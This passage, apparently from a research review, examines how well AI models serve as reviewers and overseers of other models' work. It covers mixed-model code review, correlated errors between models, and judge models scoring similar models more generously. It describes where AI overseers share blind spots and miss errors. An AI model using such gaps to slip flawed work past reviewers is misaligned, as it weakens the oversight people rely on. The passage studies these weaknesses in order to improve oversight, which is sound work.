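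Song's method of matching findings to errors may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched them by shared keywords and nearby line numbers. The descriptions of the errors were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Claude's results also varied from 29 to 56 errors across three runs, and the main comparison used the best run.

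A second model also raised false alarms. Only 31.5% of the findings in Claude's reviews and 27.5% of those in GPT-5.4's matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real flaws. Reviewer models from other companies sometimes flagged a feature or tool in Claude's work as nonexistent, perhaps because their training hadn't covered it.

Song also compared changing the model with changing the role. Three models audited two software libraries for security problems in the role of an attacker, a defender or an architect. Findings overlapped less when the model changed and the role stayed the same (average Jaccard index 0.152) than when the role changed and the model stayed the same (0.228). But the study didn't include repeated runs of the same model in the same role, so it's unclear how much either change added to ordinary random variation. Nobody checked whether the findings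 were real.

The MARS experiment did not clearly support mixing models. GPT-3.5's answers improved most when the stronger Mixtral 8x22b served as both reviewers and meta-reviewer. Mixtral's answers with GPT-3.5 in every reviewing role gave the best result overall, but other mixed panels did slightly worse than Mixtral alone. Wang and colleagues call for more research on why.

### Similar models as overseers

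Two models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models on one leaderboard of exam results were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% expected by chance. On another leaderboard the figure was 60%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

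Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If this continues, panels of different models will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more.

Similarity also affected how models judged each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on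 multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51%.

They compare this to human recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge can produce this pattern without a preference, because if it shares a misconception with the model that wrote the answer, it will mark the wrong answer correct. For AI oversight, a reviewer that makes different mistakes from the author would then be more useful than one that merely has a different persona or comes from a different company. A weaker model, though, may make different mistakes mainly by making more of them. In Song's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared fewer findings with Claude than GPT-5.4 did, but it also caught fewer errors.

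Goel and colleagues found this trend in open models from early 2025 or earlier, using multiple-choice questions that each model had to answer. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw in a long report may have the relevant knowledge but never have checked the passage. Shared reading habits could cause misses that multiple-choice questions don't reveal, and an instruction to check the text might correct them without a second model.

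### How the predictions about panels did

Research on human reviewers predicted that a second copy of a model would add less than a second person does. The available figures are consistent with this, though they measure different things. Claude's best single review caught 56 of Song's planted errors, and its best pair of reviews caught 64. At NeurIPS, the second human reviewer added about three quarters as many points as the first, but those points were criticisms of any kind rather than confirmed errors.

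When every reviewer read the same answer, the results also largely supported the prediction that personas with different tones would add little. The main exception is app testing, where the personas changed what the agents did as well as how they sounded.

No study has tested whether different checking instructions reduce shared misses more than different expert titles do. MultiVer comes closest to testing the instructions. Without its correctness agent, the panel's detection rate fell from 82.7% to 71.7%, so that agent caught flaws the others missed. But an agent that flagged code at random would also have raised the detection rate, and Rajan gives no false alarm rate for the smaller panel.
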